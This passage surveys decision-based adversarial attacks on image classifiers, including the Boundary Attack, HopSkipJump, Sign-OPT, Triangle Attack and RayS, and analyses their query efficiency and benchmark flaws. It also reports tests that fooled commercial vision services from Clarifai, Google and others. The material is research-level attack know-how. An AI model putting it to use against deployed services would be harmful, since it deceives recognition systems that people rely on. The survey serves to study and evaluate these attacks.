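They also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with and without a restriction to the smooth dimensions. When restricted to 2,352 dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the average squared distance was 2.5 times as large, which makes the distance about 1.6 times as large. In the flat-boundary model, the ratio of distances equals 1/√s, so s is about 0.4. A sixty-fourth of the dimensions would then contain 40 percent of the useful direction, and the formula predicts a 26-fold gain in speed.

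Cutting further has a cost. The attack succeeded on 95.5 percent of the images with 588 dimensions and on only 56 percent with 147.

The gain in the Boundary Attack itself was much smaller. Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs with a limit of 30,000 queries, and counted a run as successful when the mean squared difference fell below 0.001, or about 8 brightness levels. Among successful runs, the median was 4,020 queries with plain noise and 1,128 with smooth noise. Part of this 3.6-fold reduction comes not from the noise but from the smooth version using one query per move instead of two. The number of moves fell by a factor of about 1.8.

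For a stricter goal, an average L2 distance of 6.98, the two versions of the search averaged 14,217 and 2,926 queries, a nearly fivefold reduction before the same correction. These results are compatible with the predicted factor of 26, because that prediction assumes a flat boundary and the best step size throughout, and neither version met those conditions.

The step size probably also explains a result that seems to contradict the model. Among the grids Guo and colleagues compared, the finer ones made rapid progress for about 2,500 moves and then stalled, while the coarser ones were slower but kept going. Under the model, a coarser grid should bring fast early progress and a worse final image.

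However, their smooth version kept δ fixed at 0.2. On a flat boundary at an angle of 60 degrees, with 9,408 dimensions (a quarter of the frequencies in each direction), practically no sideways step of that size would keep the label, even if those dimensions contained the whole useful direction. With 147 dimensions, up to 24 percent of such steps would. A long fixed step therefore stops the finer search early but hinders the coarser one much less. To avoid choosing one grid in advance, they ran several at once and dropped the worse half every 500 moves.

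Guo and colleagues cite a 2019 study as evidence that smoothness matters, and not only the smaller number of dimensions. In that study, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found that restricting a gradient-based attack to high frequencies didn't bring the same advantage.

### Learning the noise from accepted moves

A search can also estimate which coordinates matter as it runs. The Evolutionary Attack of Dong and colleagues adapts CMA-ES, which adjusts the shape of its random noise based on earlier successes. The full method needs a huge covariance matrix, so the attack keeps only one variance per coordinate.

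For face images of 112 × 112 pixels, the attack works on a grid of 45 × 45 points with three colours, or 6,075 coordinates. Each move goes as follows:

1. The search picks a twentieth of the coordinates at random, favouring those with larger variances.
2. It draws Gaussian noise for them, leaves the others at zero, and enlarges the result to full size by interpolation.
3. It adds a step toward the target image and submits the result, using one query.
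4. If the label holds and the image is closer, it keeps the move and raises the variance of coordinates that recent accepted moves have pushed consistently in one direction.

A rejected move leaves the variances unchanged. The table compares the Evolutionary Attack with the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, using the same 100 ImageNet photographs as before. The figures are root-mean-square differences in brightness levels, calculated from the average squared error.

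| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, untargeted | 52 | 37 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Evolutionary, untargeted | 21 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Boundary, targeted | 50 | 40 | 29 | 3.9 |
| Evolutionary, targeted | 32 | 14 | 8.5 | 1.3 |

In the untargeted setting, the advantage was fivefold after 10,000 queries and twofold after 100,000. It lasted longer in the targeted setting, where the Evolutionary Attack was still about three times as close at the end.

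The learned variances contributed little to this improvement. Dong and colleagues tested the parts of their method on SphereFace, a face-recognition network. They altered photographs until the network no longer matched them to another picture of the same person. After 10,000 queries, the Boundary Attack was 6.7 levels from the target image. An Evolutionary Attack without learned variances, coordinate selection or a coarse grid was 4.1 levels away. The lower distance is probably due to its use of one query per move and a different step-size rule. Learning the variances reduced the distance only to 4.0. Selecting coordinates reduced it to 3.3, or 3.6 if the selection ignored the variances. The complete method, with the coarse grid, reached 1.5.

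The biggest single improvement again came from smoothness, which the designers had built in. It isn't surprising that the search itself learned so little. If a fifth of the moves succeed, 10,000 queries yield about 2,000 accepted moves, each consisting mostly of noise that neither helped nor hurt. These moves provide little evidence for ranking 37,632 coordinates. A grid of 15 × 15 points was again too coarse and left noticeably larger differences at the end, as the limit on s predicts.

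*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) introduces DACES, another attack based on CMA-ES. Its querying method fits 80 percent more generations of candidates into the same number of queries. DACES had the best average performance in a comparison with four recent attacks.

### Letting a program design the moves

People designed all the proposals described so far. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *AutoDA*, built a program that searches for better ones automatically. The program keeps the frame of the search fixed, including greedy acceptance, and varies only the formula that turns the target image, the current image and some Gaussian noise into the next candidate. It assembles these formulas at random from ten basic operations on numbers and vectors.

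In 50 runs the program generated about 125 billion formulas. It rejected 45.5 percent because they ignored one of the inputs and 54.5 percent because they didn't bring the image closer to the target. It tested the remaining formulas, about 35 million, on a small, fast network that distinguished two classes of CIFAR-10 images, running each formula for 100 steps and then the best in each batch for 10,000.

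The best formula from each run reduced the distance to an average of 1.8 percent of its starting value, and the runs differed by only a few percent. This agreement suggests that the best formulas were near the limit of what formulas of this kind can do.

The two best formulas have only 10 and 13 statements. On larger CIFAR-10 networks, they did much better than the Boundary Attack. For about the first 7,000 queries, they also approached the target faster than every expert-designed attack in the comparison, but they ended slightly farther from it than Sign-OPT, a method that estimates the direction of the boundary.

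Fu and colleagues conclude that the expert-designed attacks are close to optimal within this search space. But the space is narrow. Its basic operations on whole vectors don't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so the program probably could not have found smooth noise, the change that helped most in the other studies.

In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to a language model, GPT-3.5, which wrote and revised formulas over 20 generations of ten candidates each. Each candidate's score was its mean distance after up to 8,000 queries on eight CIFAR-10 images. On a larger set of 1,000 images, the winning formula reached a mean L2 distance of 0.25, compared with 0.39 for the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump did far worse than both in the same test, with a mean of 1.36, although the AutoDA study treats it as one of the best methods available. This reversal suggests that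 something in the set-up put HopSkipJump at a disadvantage, which makes the other two figures harder to trust.

### What the benchmarks cannot settle

Which method wins these comparisons depends on the distance and query limit chosen. AutoDA's formulas would come first in a test limited to 5,000 queries but lose to Sign-OPT in one limited to 20,000. The success thresholds of 8 and 13 brightness levels cover only the early part of the search, so they don't show which noise is best for finding the nearest image. The thresholds are also based on L2 distance, and people may notice smooth blotches more or less easily than fine grain of the same total size.

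The starting image matters most in short runs. With plain noise on ResNet-50, the median successful run in Guo and colleagues' cosine-noise study was within 8 levels of the target after 4,020 queries, while the average in Dong and colleagues' Evolutionary Attack study was still 17 levels away after 10,000. The hardest images raise an average more than a median, which accounts for some of the gap. But Guo and colleagues also began with a ten-step binary search that brought the starting image to the boundary, while Dong and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack at its default settings.

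Brunner and colleagues used the most favourable starting images. For every photograph, they searched the whole ImageNet validation set for the most similar picture with the required label, then moved it to the decision boundary in about ten queries. Their plain Boundary Attack did better than earlier papers had reported, which they suspected was due to either these starting images or their step sizes. Someone with only one photograph of the required class, such as a Dalmatian, shouldn't expect the same success rates.

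The starting image hardly matters in long runs. Dong and colleagues repeated their attacks on three face recognisers, starting from a different photograph of the person to be imitated. After 100,000 queries, the average squared errors were within about 12 percent of the original ones.

The experiments also cover few networks. Brunner and colleagues ran their ablation on one ImageNet network, and the cosine-noise results for the Boundary Attack also come from one. Those two networks, like the face recognisers and CIFAR-10 models in the other studies, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The share of the useful direction that lies in smooth patterns depends on the network, so the 40 percent estimate may not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

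## Comparisons with methods that also learn from rejected moves

A greedy search discards every move that loses the required label, but it could use these failures to choose later moves. On a flat boundary, if a short sideways step leads out of the decision region, the opposite step leads into it. In the two-pixel example, the failed turn to (2.99, −0.30) shows that the other turn will work. Ignoring this matters little when there are only two ways to turn, but a photograph has 150,527 sideways dimensions, so the search will practically never draw the opposite of a failed step by chance.

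A single answer from the classifier rules out only half of the possible directions, but several hundred answers together give a rough estimate of the useful one. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) attribute the Boundary Attack's inefficiency partly to its rejection of failed moves. Their attack, HopSkipJump, averages all the answers, whether yes or no.

### How HopSkipJump works

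Each round of HopSkipJump has three steps:

1. The search moves the current image along the straight line toward the target image, using binary search to find where the label changes.
2. From this boundary point it tries many very short random changes, with one query for each. It adds up the directions that kept the label and subtracts the directions that lost it.
3. It moves the image in the resulting direction. In round t, the first attempt has length d/√t, where d is the distance to the target image, and the search halves this length until the image has the required label.

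The third step takes the image away from the boundary and into the region, so that the next binary search can bring it closer to the target. The estimated direction is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\phi_b-\bar\phi\right)u_b$$

Here B is the number of random changes, and each u_b is a random direction of length 1. The answer φ_b is 1 if the changed image kept the required label and −1 otherwise, and φ̄ is the average answer. The parts of the random directions that run along the boundary point every way and mostly cancel, while the perpendicular parts add up because the minus signs reverse the outward ones. Subtracting φ̄ helps when the image lies slightly inside the region and most changes keep the label, because the surplus of positive answers would otherwise add noise.

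Chen and colleagues set the length of each random change to d/n, where n is the number of coordinates. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a distance of 30, each change has a total length of 0.0002. That is about a twentieth of one brightness level for the whole picture, so only a classifier that accepts fractional pixel values can respond to it. The boundary point must also be very precise, because a random change typically moves the image toward or away from the boundary by only 1/388 of the change's length. If the image is much farther inside than that, nearly every answer is yes. Finding the boundary this precisely takes about 26 queries. The number of random changes is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of t, so the search completes about five rounds in 1,000 queries and a little over 40 in 20,000.

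HopSkipJump's convergence theorem concerns an idealised version that knows the exact direction perpendicular to the boundary. If its steps have length d/t^q, with q between 1/2 and 1, then the boundary angle θ after t rounds satisfies

$$0 \le 1-\cos\theta_t \le c\,t^{\,q-1}$$

for some constant c. The proof assumes a classifier with two classes whose score varies smoothly and has a definite slope everywhere on the boundary. The angle therefore shrinks to zero, as it does at the nearest image, but also at any other local minimum and at saddle points. The bound is also slow. Even with q close to 1/2, cutting it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

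Chen and colleagues ran the attack with q = 1/2, which the theorem excludes, and with an estimated direction instead of the exact one. A second theorem shows that the expected direction of the estimate approaches the true perpendicular as the random changes get shorter. But an average over a few hundred answers is still noisy, so the two theorems together give no guarantee for the attack in practice.

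### How much closer it gets

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network. They also tested Opt-attack, which searches over directions from the target image. The table gives the median L2 distance from the target image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On this scale, a distance of 10 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 6.6 brightness levels.

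| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt-attack, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Opt-attack, targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In the untargeted setting, the Boundary Attack's images were 14 times as far from the originals as HopSkipJump's after 5,000 queries and three times as far after 20,000. The difference looks smaller when measured in queries. In both the untargeted and targeted settings, the Boundary Attack took four times as many queries (20,000 instead of 5,000) to get about as close as HopSkipJump.

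On MNIST, where images have only 784 coordinates, HopSkipJump's median distance in untargeted attacks was 1.67 after 5,000 queries, compared with 5.45 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries the medians were almost equal, at 1.48 for HopSkipJump and 1.50 for the Boundary Attack. Learning from rejected moves made the search faster on MNIST but hardly improved the final image.

### How much averaging should help

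The flat-boundary model gives an idea of how large the advantage should be. Suppose the search tries N random sideways directions and averages them with the signs of their answers. If N is much smaller than n, the squared cosine of the angle between this average and the useful direction is about

$$\frac{2N}{\pi n}$$

Xu and colleagues derive nearly the same formula for random directions that are all perpendicular to one another. For a photograph and 400 samples, the cosine of the angle between the average and the useful direction is about 0.04. The two are still almost perpendicular, but the average is about 16 times better aligned with the useful direction than a single random direction is.

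A step of the best length along the average shortens the distance by a share of half the squared cosine times tan²θ. Dividing by the N queries gives an average gain per query of

$$\frac{\tan^2\theta}{\pi n}\approx\frac{0.318\,\tan^2\theta}{n}$$

The best greedy search gains 0.2025 tan²θ/n, so averaging is only 1.57 times as fast. Both rates keep the factor 1/n because each query returns one yes-or-no answer about a random direction.

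Averaging has a larger advantage once the queries used to find the boundary are counted. A greedy search includes an inward step in every move, which cuts its best rate to 0.083 tan²θ/n with one query per move and even lower with two. HopSkipJump uses about 30 queries on the binary search and the step length for every several hundred samples. With 400 samples, it would keep 93 percent of its rate, making it 3.6 times as fast as the greedy search with one query per move and 4.4 times as fast as the version with two. This agrees well with the fourfold ratio that Chen and colleagues measured.

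The model doesn't explain why the Boundary Attack started so slowly. Its median untargeted distance fell only from 36.86 to 31.95 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, although early progress should be fast. Its step sizes are a likely cause. In the model, the best sideways step at the start of a run can be about 30 times as long as the common default of 0.01, and the search needs time to lengthen its steps. In Guo and colleagues' cosine-noise study, the median successful run with plain noise came within 8 brightness levels after about 4,000 queries on the same type of network, while half of Chen and colleagues' runs were still at least 21 levels away after 5,000. So the fourteenfold gap probably reflects the settings as much as greedy acceptance.

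Chen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the L-AutoDA study's mean distance of 1.36 for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. In their untargeted tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, HopSkipJump's median distance was about 0.2 after 5,000 queries. A mean can be well above a median, but a difference this large suggests that HopSkipJump ran poorly in the L-AutoDA test.

HopSkipJump also loses part of its advantage late in the search, because it draws its random changes from all directions, not just sideways ones. Some of the classifier's answers then depend mainly on whether the change pointed toward or away from the target image, which doesn't help the method choose a sideways direction. In the model, this multiplies the gain by sin²θ, a loss of about 1 percent at 84 degrees but more than 80 percent at 25 degrees.

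### Searching over directions

Opt-attack, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2019, and its successors search for the direction v with the smallest entry distance, meaning the distance at which a straight line from the target image x first reaches the required label:

$$g(v)=\min\left\{r>0:\ \Phi\!\left(x+r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right)=1\right\}$$

*Ray search* looks for the direction in which an image has to move the least before the classifier mislabels it. That distance, g, usually changes gradually with the direction, so the search can estimate its slope and follow it downhill. The label alone gives no slope to follow because it can only be right or wrong. Opt-attack estimates the slope by measuring g in slightly different directions and comparing the values. Each measurement needs a binary search, so every estimate takes many queries.

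Sign-OPT (2020) needs only one query per direction because it checks whether g increases, not by how much. It turns the direction slightly, keeps the distance at its current value, and submits the image at that point. If the image is adversarial, g has not increased; otherwise, it has. Sign-OPT then multiplies each direction by the sign of its result and averages them, typically 200 at a time.

Sign-OPT submits the same image as the Boundary Attack's sideways candidate, but it uses both kinds of answer to choose a direction before it moves. Since all its samples are sideways, it should also avoid HopSkipJump's slowdown at small boundary angles.

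It is unclear whether ray search beats the Boundary Attack. In Chen and colleagues' table, untargeted Opt-attack was ahead at 1,000 and 5,000 queries but almost twice as far from the target at 20,000. There is also reason to doubt the early lead, because Brunner and colleagues got better results from the plain Boundary Attack than earlier papers had reported. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) acknowledges that earlier ray-search methods had not outperformed attacks that move along the boundary, and suggests that this is why researchers neglected them.

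### Circles and triangles

Other attacks use plane geometry to choose each move and don't estimate a slope at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, describe one called SurFree. In each round it picks a random direction v at a right angle to the line from the target image to the current one. With u for the direction of that line, it tries images of the form

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+d\cos\beta\,\left(u\cos\beta+v\sin\beta\right)$$

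As the angle β varies, these images form a circle whose diameter is the line from the target to the current image. Their distance from the target is d cos β, so every other point on the circle is closer to the target than the current image is. SurFree uses binary search to find where the circle meets the boundary.

If the boundary is flat, the circle crosses it at the nearest boundary point in that plane. In the two-pixel example, the circle through the target (0, 0) and the dead end (3, 0) also passes through the best image, (0.3, 0.9). A search along this circle would therefore solve the example in one round, whereas the sideways and inward steps took about twelve turns.

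A photograph has far too many planes for this to work so well. On a flat boundary, the best point in a random plane reduces sin θ by an average fraction of 0.5/n. Averaging reduces it by 0.318/n per query, so searching the circle is more efficient only if it takes fewer than about 1.6 queries per plane. It takes more, because the search has to find which way to turn and then locate the crossing. In practice, these attacks choose their random directions from smooth patterns, which reduces the number of dimensions.

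The Triangle Attack goes further and drops the requirement that the current image lie on the boundary. The target image, the current image and the next one form a triangle. On SurFree's circle, the angle at the next image is always 90 degrees. The Triangle Attack lets this angle α vary by up to 0.1 radian either way. For a given turn β at the target image, the law of sines gives

$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d}=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha}$$

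A larger α brings the next image closer to the target but is more likely to lose the label. The attack raises α by 0.01 radian after a success and lowers it by 0.0005 after a failure, so the changes balance when about one attempt in 21 succeeds. It also uses a rejection to choose its next move. If a turn loses the label, the attack tries the same turn in the opposite direction, and it abandons the plane if both fail.

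To test whether it helps to let the image leave the boundary, Wang and colleagues added a binary search that returned the image to it in every round. The success rate within 1,000 queries fell steadily as they made this search more precise, so the added precision wasn't worth the extra queries, at least for an attack that doesn't average answers. HopSkipJump needs the search because its tiny random changes reveal nothing unless the image is almost exactly on the boundary.

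The same study tested several attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the share of runs on a ResNet-18 network that came within each of two distances of the target image in 1,000 queries. The distances are root-mean-square differences in brightness levels.

| Attack | Within 12.8 levels | Within 2.6 levels |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| SurFree | 87.0% | 36.0% |
| Triangle Attack | 94.0% | 51.5% |
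| Triangle Attack, working directly on pixels | 17.5% | 3.0% |

The standard Triangle Attack works with the lowest tenth of the frequencies in the cosine transform. When it worked directly on pixels, it did much worse than HopSkipJump. This agrees with the flat-boundary estimate that the geometry alone isn't especially efficient. Most of the Triangle Attack's lead comes from using smooth patterns, which also brought the largest gains in the experiments with the Boundary Attack.

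The Triangle Attack also loses its lead in longer runs. Even with up to 10,000 queries, it brought no more than 60 percent of the photographs within 2.6 levels. Wang and colleagues then ran it for 2,000 queries before switching to the averaging method of QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its random changes from smooth patterns or other restricted sets. This combination reached 95 percent in 7,000 queries, while the best of the other attacks reached 92 percent in 9,000.

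### Momentum and surrogate networks

Xu and colleagues' 2025 attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It keeps the current direction and a second direction that accumulates earlier slope estimates. In each round it estimates the slope at a point between the two, slightly ahead of the current direction, and updates both. A second version, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from surrogate networks to the directions it tries and uses extra queries to measure how much they help.

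If g is smooth and convex, the error bound for an idealised version of PARS-OPT shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds. The corresponding bound for Sign-OPT shrinks in proportion to (ln T)/T. These rates are a poor guide to results on a real network, where g may be neither convex nor smooth.

Xu and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. They included two greedy methods derived from the Boundary Attack, the Biased Boundary Attack and the Evolutionary Attack, but not the Boundary Attack itself. The table shows mean L2 distances on an Inception-v4 network.

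| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary, one surrogate | 28.44 | 14.19 | 56.28 | 22.63 |
| Evolutionary | 42.66 | 10.84 | 65.06 | 15.61 |
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 19.52 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 74.89 | 23.15 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
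| ARS-OPT, fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |

The Evolutionary Attack came closer than HopSkipJump in all four columns, although it uses rejected moves only to adjust its step size. Xu and colleagues list both as running without dimension reduction, so smooth noise doesn't explain this result. Under the flat-boundary model, HopSkipJump would have had a clear lead. Greedy acceptance therefore seems less of a handicap than the comparison with the original Boundary Attack suggests, provided the search uses one query per move and a good step-size rule.

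Momentum had mixed effects. ARS-OPT improved on Sign-OPT by 22 percent after 20,000 queries in the targeted setting, but was slightly worse after 10,000 in the untargeted setting. Drawing the random directions from 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203 helped much more, cutting the untargeted distance after 10,000 queries from 9.30 to 3.92.

Surrogates helped most at the start. After 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks, PARS-OPT with two surrogates was less than half as far from the target image as ARS-OPT with fewer dimensions. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks, it was 67 percent farther away than ARS-OPT with fewer dimensions. The Biased Boundary Attack similarly started well ahead of HopSkipJump but later fell behind it.

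### Searching in a compressed image space

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from that code. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search among these codes instead of pixel values. Because reconstruction blurs a picture, they reconstruct both the original code and an altered one and add the difference between the two pictures to the target image, rather than submitting the reconstruction itself.

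The search itself comes from CGBA, a 2023 attack that combines averaging with SurFree's circle. CGBA estimates the perpendicular to the boundary from several hundred of the classifier's answers or fewer, then runs a binary search along the circle in the plane that contains this estimate. This plane is much better than a random one, so the binary search is worth the queries it uses.

In tests on ImageNet, Khine and colleagues used 200 photographs or pairs of photographs for each network. On ResNet-50, their attack had a mean untargeted L2 distance of 7.3 after 1,000 queries, compared with 29.0 for HopSkipJump. In the targeted attacks, the distances after 10,000 queries were 12.8 and 21.6. Some of the targeted lead may come from information that a hard-label attacker doesn't have. When the starting code doesn't produce the required label, the method adjusts it by following the gradient of a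 classification loss, and a hard-label attacker can't compute that gradient for the network under attack.

On a vision transformer in the untargeted setting, their attack was ahead of CGBA after 1,000 queries (11.0 against 13.2) but behind it after 10,000 (3.1 against 1.7). This pattern is expected from a search confined to fewer dimensions.

Khine and colleagues and Xu and colleagues rank the older attacks differently. In Xu and colleagues' targeted tests on Inception-v4, CGBA-H, a version of CGBA for targeted attacks, reached 20.0 after 10,000 queries, compared with 27.5 for Sign-OPT and 33.0 for HopSkipJump (lower is better). On ResNet-50, Khine and colleagues found that HopSkipJump did best, with a mean of 21.6, compared with 50.4 for CGBA-H and 69.6 for Sign-OPT. A few very bad runs can raise a mean, but HopSkipJump also had the lowest median, at 18.2 compared with 41.1 for Sign-OPT.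 The two studies used different networks and starting images, so either ranking may depend on those choices and on the attacks' settings.

### A return to greedy acceptance

The attacks with the best results in fewer than 1,000 queries have gone back to greedy acceptance. They limit the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, instead of the L2 distance. Changing every value by the full permitted amount often works well under this limit, so the search only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value.

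RayS (2020) starts with a direction that raises every pixel value. It divides the values into blocks and reverses the change to one block at a time, keeping the reversal only if the boundary is closer in the new direction. It then repeats this with smaller blocks. A later attack, ADBA, saves queries by comparing two reversals directly instead of measuring the distance to the boundary for each.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues changed the starting direction and the blocks. The search starts from a random pattern, drawn before any query, whose mix of broad and fine waves follows that of the photograph. Neighbouring values that have the same sign in this pattern form a block, and the search reverses whole blocks. This reduces the 150,528 separate choices to between about 6,000 and 20,000.

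Their untargeted test used 200 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, and let each pixel value change by at most about 13 brightness levels. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded within each query limit. TtBA is another recent attack that estimates the perpendicular to the boundary. It mixes this estimate with the current direction and checks the boundary's curvature to escape local minima.

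| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| TtBA | 0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

The new attack's lead over ADBA is large at 50 queries and small at 1,000, which suggests that the lead comes mostly from the new attack's starting direction. The average distance from the target image to the boundary was 0.08 along that direction and at least 0.35 along the starting directions of RayS and ADBA, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

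The figures for HopSkipJump are harder to trust. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded within their limit of 0.05 on only 21 percent of the photographs, even with 5,000 queries. In Chen and colleagues' own test of their L∞ version, also on a ResNet-50, half of the photographs needed a change of at most 0.017 after 5,000 queries. Liu and colleagues may have run the L2 version or used unsuitable settings. Their comparison with RayS and ADBA, which search in the same way as their own attack, is more convincing.

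Targeted attacks remain much harder under this kind of limit, because most choices of which pixel values to raise and which to lower never lead to the required label at any distance. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) offers a way to find a first choice that does. It takes an image that already has the required label and rotates it, crops it, recolours it or adds noise. For each variant, it records whether each pixel value is above or below that of the image under attack, and uses one query to test whether moving in those directions produces the label. Once a variant passes, the attack continues as in RayS.

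Yuan and colleagues tested GuidedRay on 1,000 photographs with DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, and allowed changes of up to 51 brightness levels, which people can easily see. GuidedRay succeeded on 24.6 percent of the photographs within 1,000 queries and 40.2 percent within 5,000. HopSkipJump succeeded on 18.3 and 35.5 percent, and RayS on none. GuidedRay's success rate within 5,000 queries rose to 77.4 percent when it had 30 images with the required label instead of one, a bigger difference than that between GuidedRay and HopSkipJump.

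Greedy acceptance also doesn't prevent a search from remembering its failures. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, published in November, extend the pixel-resetting Pointwise Attack. Their version resets groups of values together and still keeps only the successful resets. But it also records for each value how many tests succeeded (a) and failed (f), and gives it the score

$$\frac{a+1}{a+f+2}$$

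One of its strategies tries the groups with the highest average scores first. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attacks, chooses among several strategies and group sizes based on the search's progress. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that could leave at most 1 percent of the values changed, this method succeeded in 61 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for SparseEvo, which evolves the set of changed pixels, and 0 percent for the original Pointwise Attack.

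## Tests on commercial image-recognition services

The comparisons so far used networks that researchers ran on their own computers. When they test a commercial service, they don't know the network, the full list of labels, or how the service resizes and compresses a picture before classifying it. They also pay for their queries and have to stay within a request limit.

### Brands and celebrities on Clarifai

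In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that offers image recognition online. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The researchers chose photographs in which the brand or face was clearly visible, cropped and resized them to 100 × 100 pixels, and checked that Clarifai identified each one correctly. The search received only the top name, although Clarifai also returned confidence scores. An altered image counted as a success if Clarifai gave a different name or none at all.

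Brendel and colleagues show five altered images for each model. These examples show that an attacker can mislead a live service using only its decisions. The paper gives no success rate or query counts, so readers can't tell how often the attack works. Even if it worked only 55 percent of the time, five random attempts would all succeed about one time in 20, and these photographs were not a random sample.

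The Clarifai models were harder to attack than research networks such as VGG-19. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference from the original was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for most photographs, compared with about 10⁻⁷ on the research networks. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, that is a root-mean-square difference of 8 to 25 levels, compared with 0.08. Brendel and colleagues say that the noise was slightly noticeable in some images but that most were close to indistinguishable from the originals. That description fits the lower end of the range better, since a difference of 25 levels is heavy noise.

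For a few photographs, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the search reached a distance of about 10⁻⁷. This is equivalent to changing about 195 of the 30,000 values in a colour image of this size by one level. Clarifai must already have been very close to a different answer on those photographs. The distances differed by a factor of 100 or more within one small, hand-picked set, so it is risky to generalise from any one example.

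### A bear and a missing pedestrian

Brunner and colleagues tested their biased version of the Boundary Attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels for each picture. In the first of two examples, they tried to make Google label a photograph of a person as a bear. The top label had to contain the word "bear", so "grizzly bear" and "brown bear" also counted, and words such as "face" and "person" could not appear anywhere in the list. After 346 queries, Google returned only the labels "Bear", "Carnivore" and "Grizzly Bear".

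The second example was a street scene that Google had labelled "Pedestrian" with 91 percent confidence. The condition was that the list contain neither "pedestrian" nor related words such as "walking" and "clothes". After 1,000 queries, the list consisted mostly of words for cars, along with "Fun".

The changes were still visible in both pictures. Brunner and colleagues considered them small enough to fool an unsuspecting person, but did not test this with viewers. The search received only a yes or no for each query, but working out that answer required the whole list of labels. With a service that returns only its top label, they could not have checked that every word for a person was gone.

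Two examples are also too few to show how many photographs would have needed far more queries or would never have met the condition. Brunner and colleagues' research test gives a better idea of how often the attack fails. On an ImageNet network, their best version succeeded on only 10 percent of photographs within 1,000 queries, although the test's distance threshold may have been stricter than their judgement of what would fool a person.

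### Success rates on four services

The January 2026 study by Liu and colleagues gives success rates instead of examples. They ran their block-reversing attack and the earlier ADBA on services from Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu, using only the services' decisions. The attacks were untargeted and could change each pixel value by at most 13 or 25 brightness levels. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

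| Service | ADBA, 13 levels | Liu and colleagues, 13 levels | ADBA, 25 levels | Liu and colleagues, 25 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Google | 53 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Tencent | 33 | 75 | 56 | 97 |
| Baidu | 65 | 90 | 80 | 99 |

With the 13-level limit, the median successful run of the new attack took 21 to 23 queries. These medians exclude failed runs, so they understate the number of queries needed to attack an arbitrary photograph.

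The success rates also depend on how long each search was allowed to run. ADBA's successful runs averaged 105 queries on Imagga but only 26 to 28 on the other three services. This suggests that Liu and colleagues stopped the searches much earlier on those three, perhaps after about 50 queries. If so, longer searches might have succeeded on many of the photographs counted as failures for Tencent.

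The paper's standard test uses 200 images, but its success rates for the commercial services are all whole percentages. That would be unlikely with 200 images unless the figures were rounded, so the samples may have been closer to 100 images. With 100 images, a rate of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which still leaves the new attack clearly ahead of ADBA on Google and Tencent.

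The services seem easier to attack than research models. With a limit of 50 queries, the same attack succeeded on 55 percent of photographs against a ResNet-50. The labels may explain the difference. Brunner and colleagues point out that Google's service has many nearly redundant labels, so its top label can change and still be correct. They argue that an untargeted attack is hardly adversarial if it only replaces one breed of cat with another.

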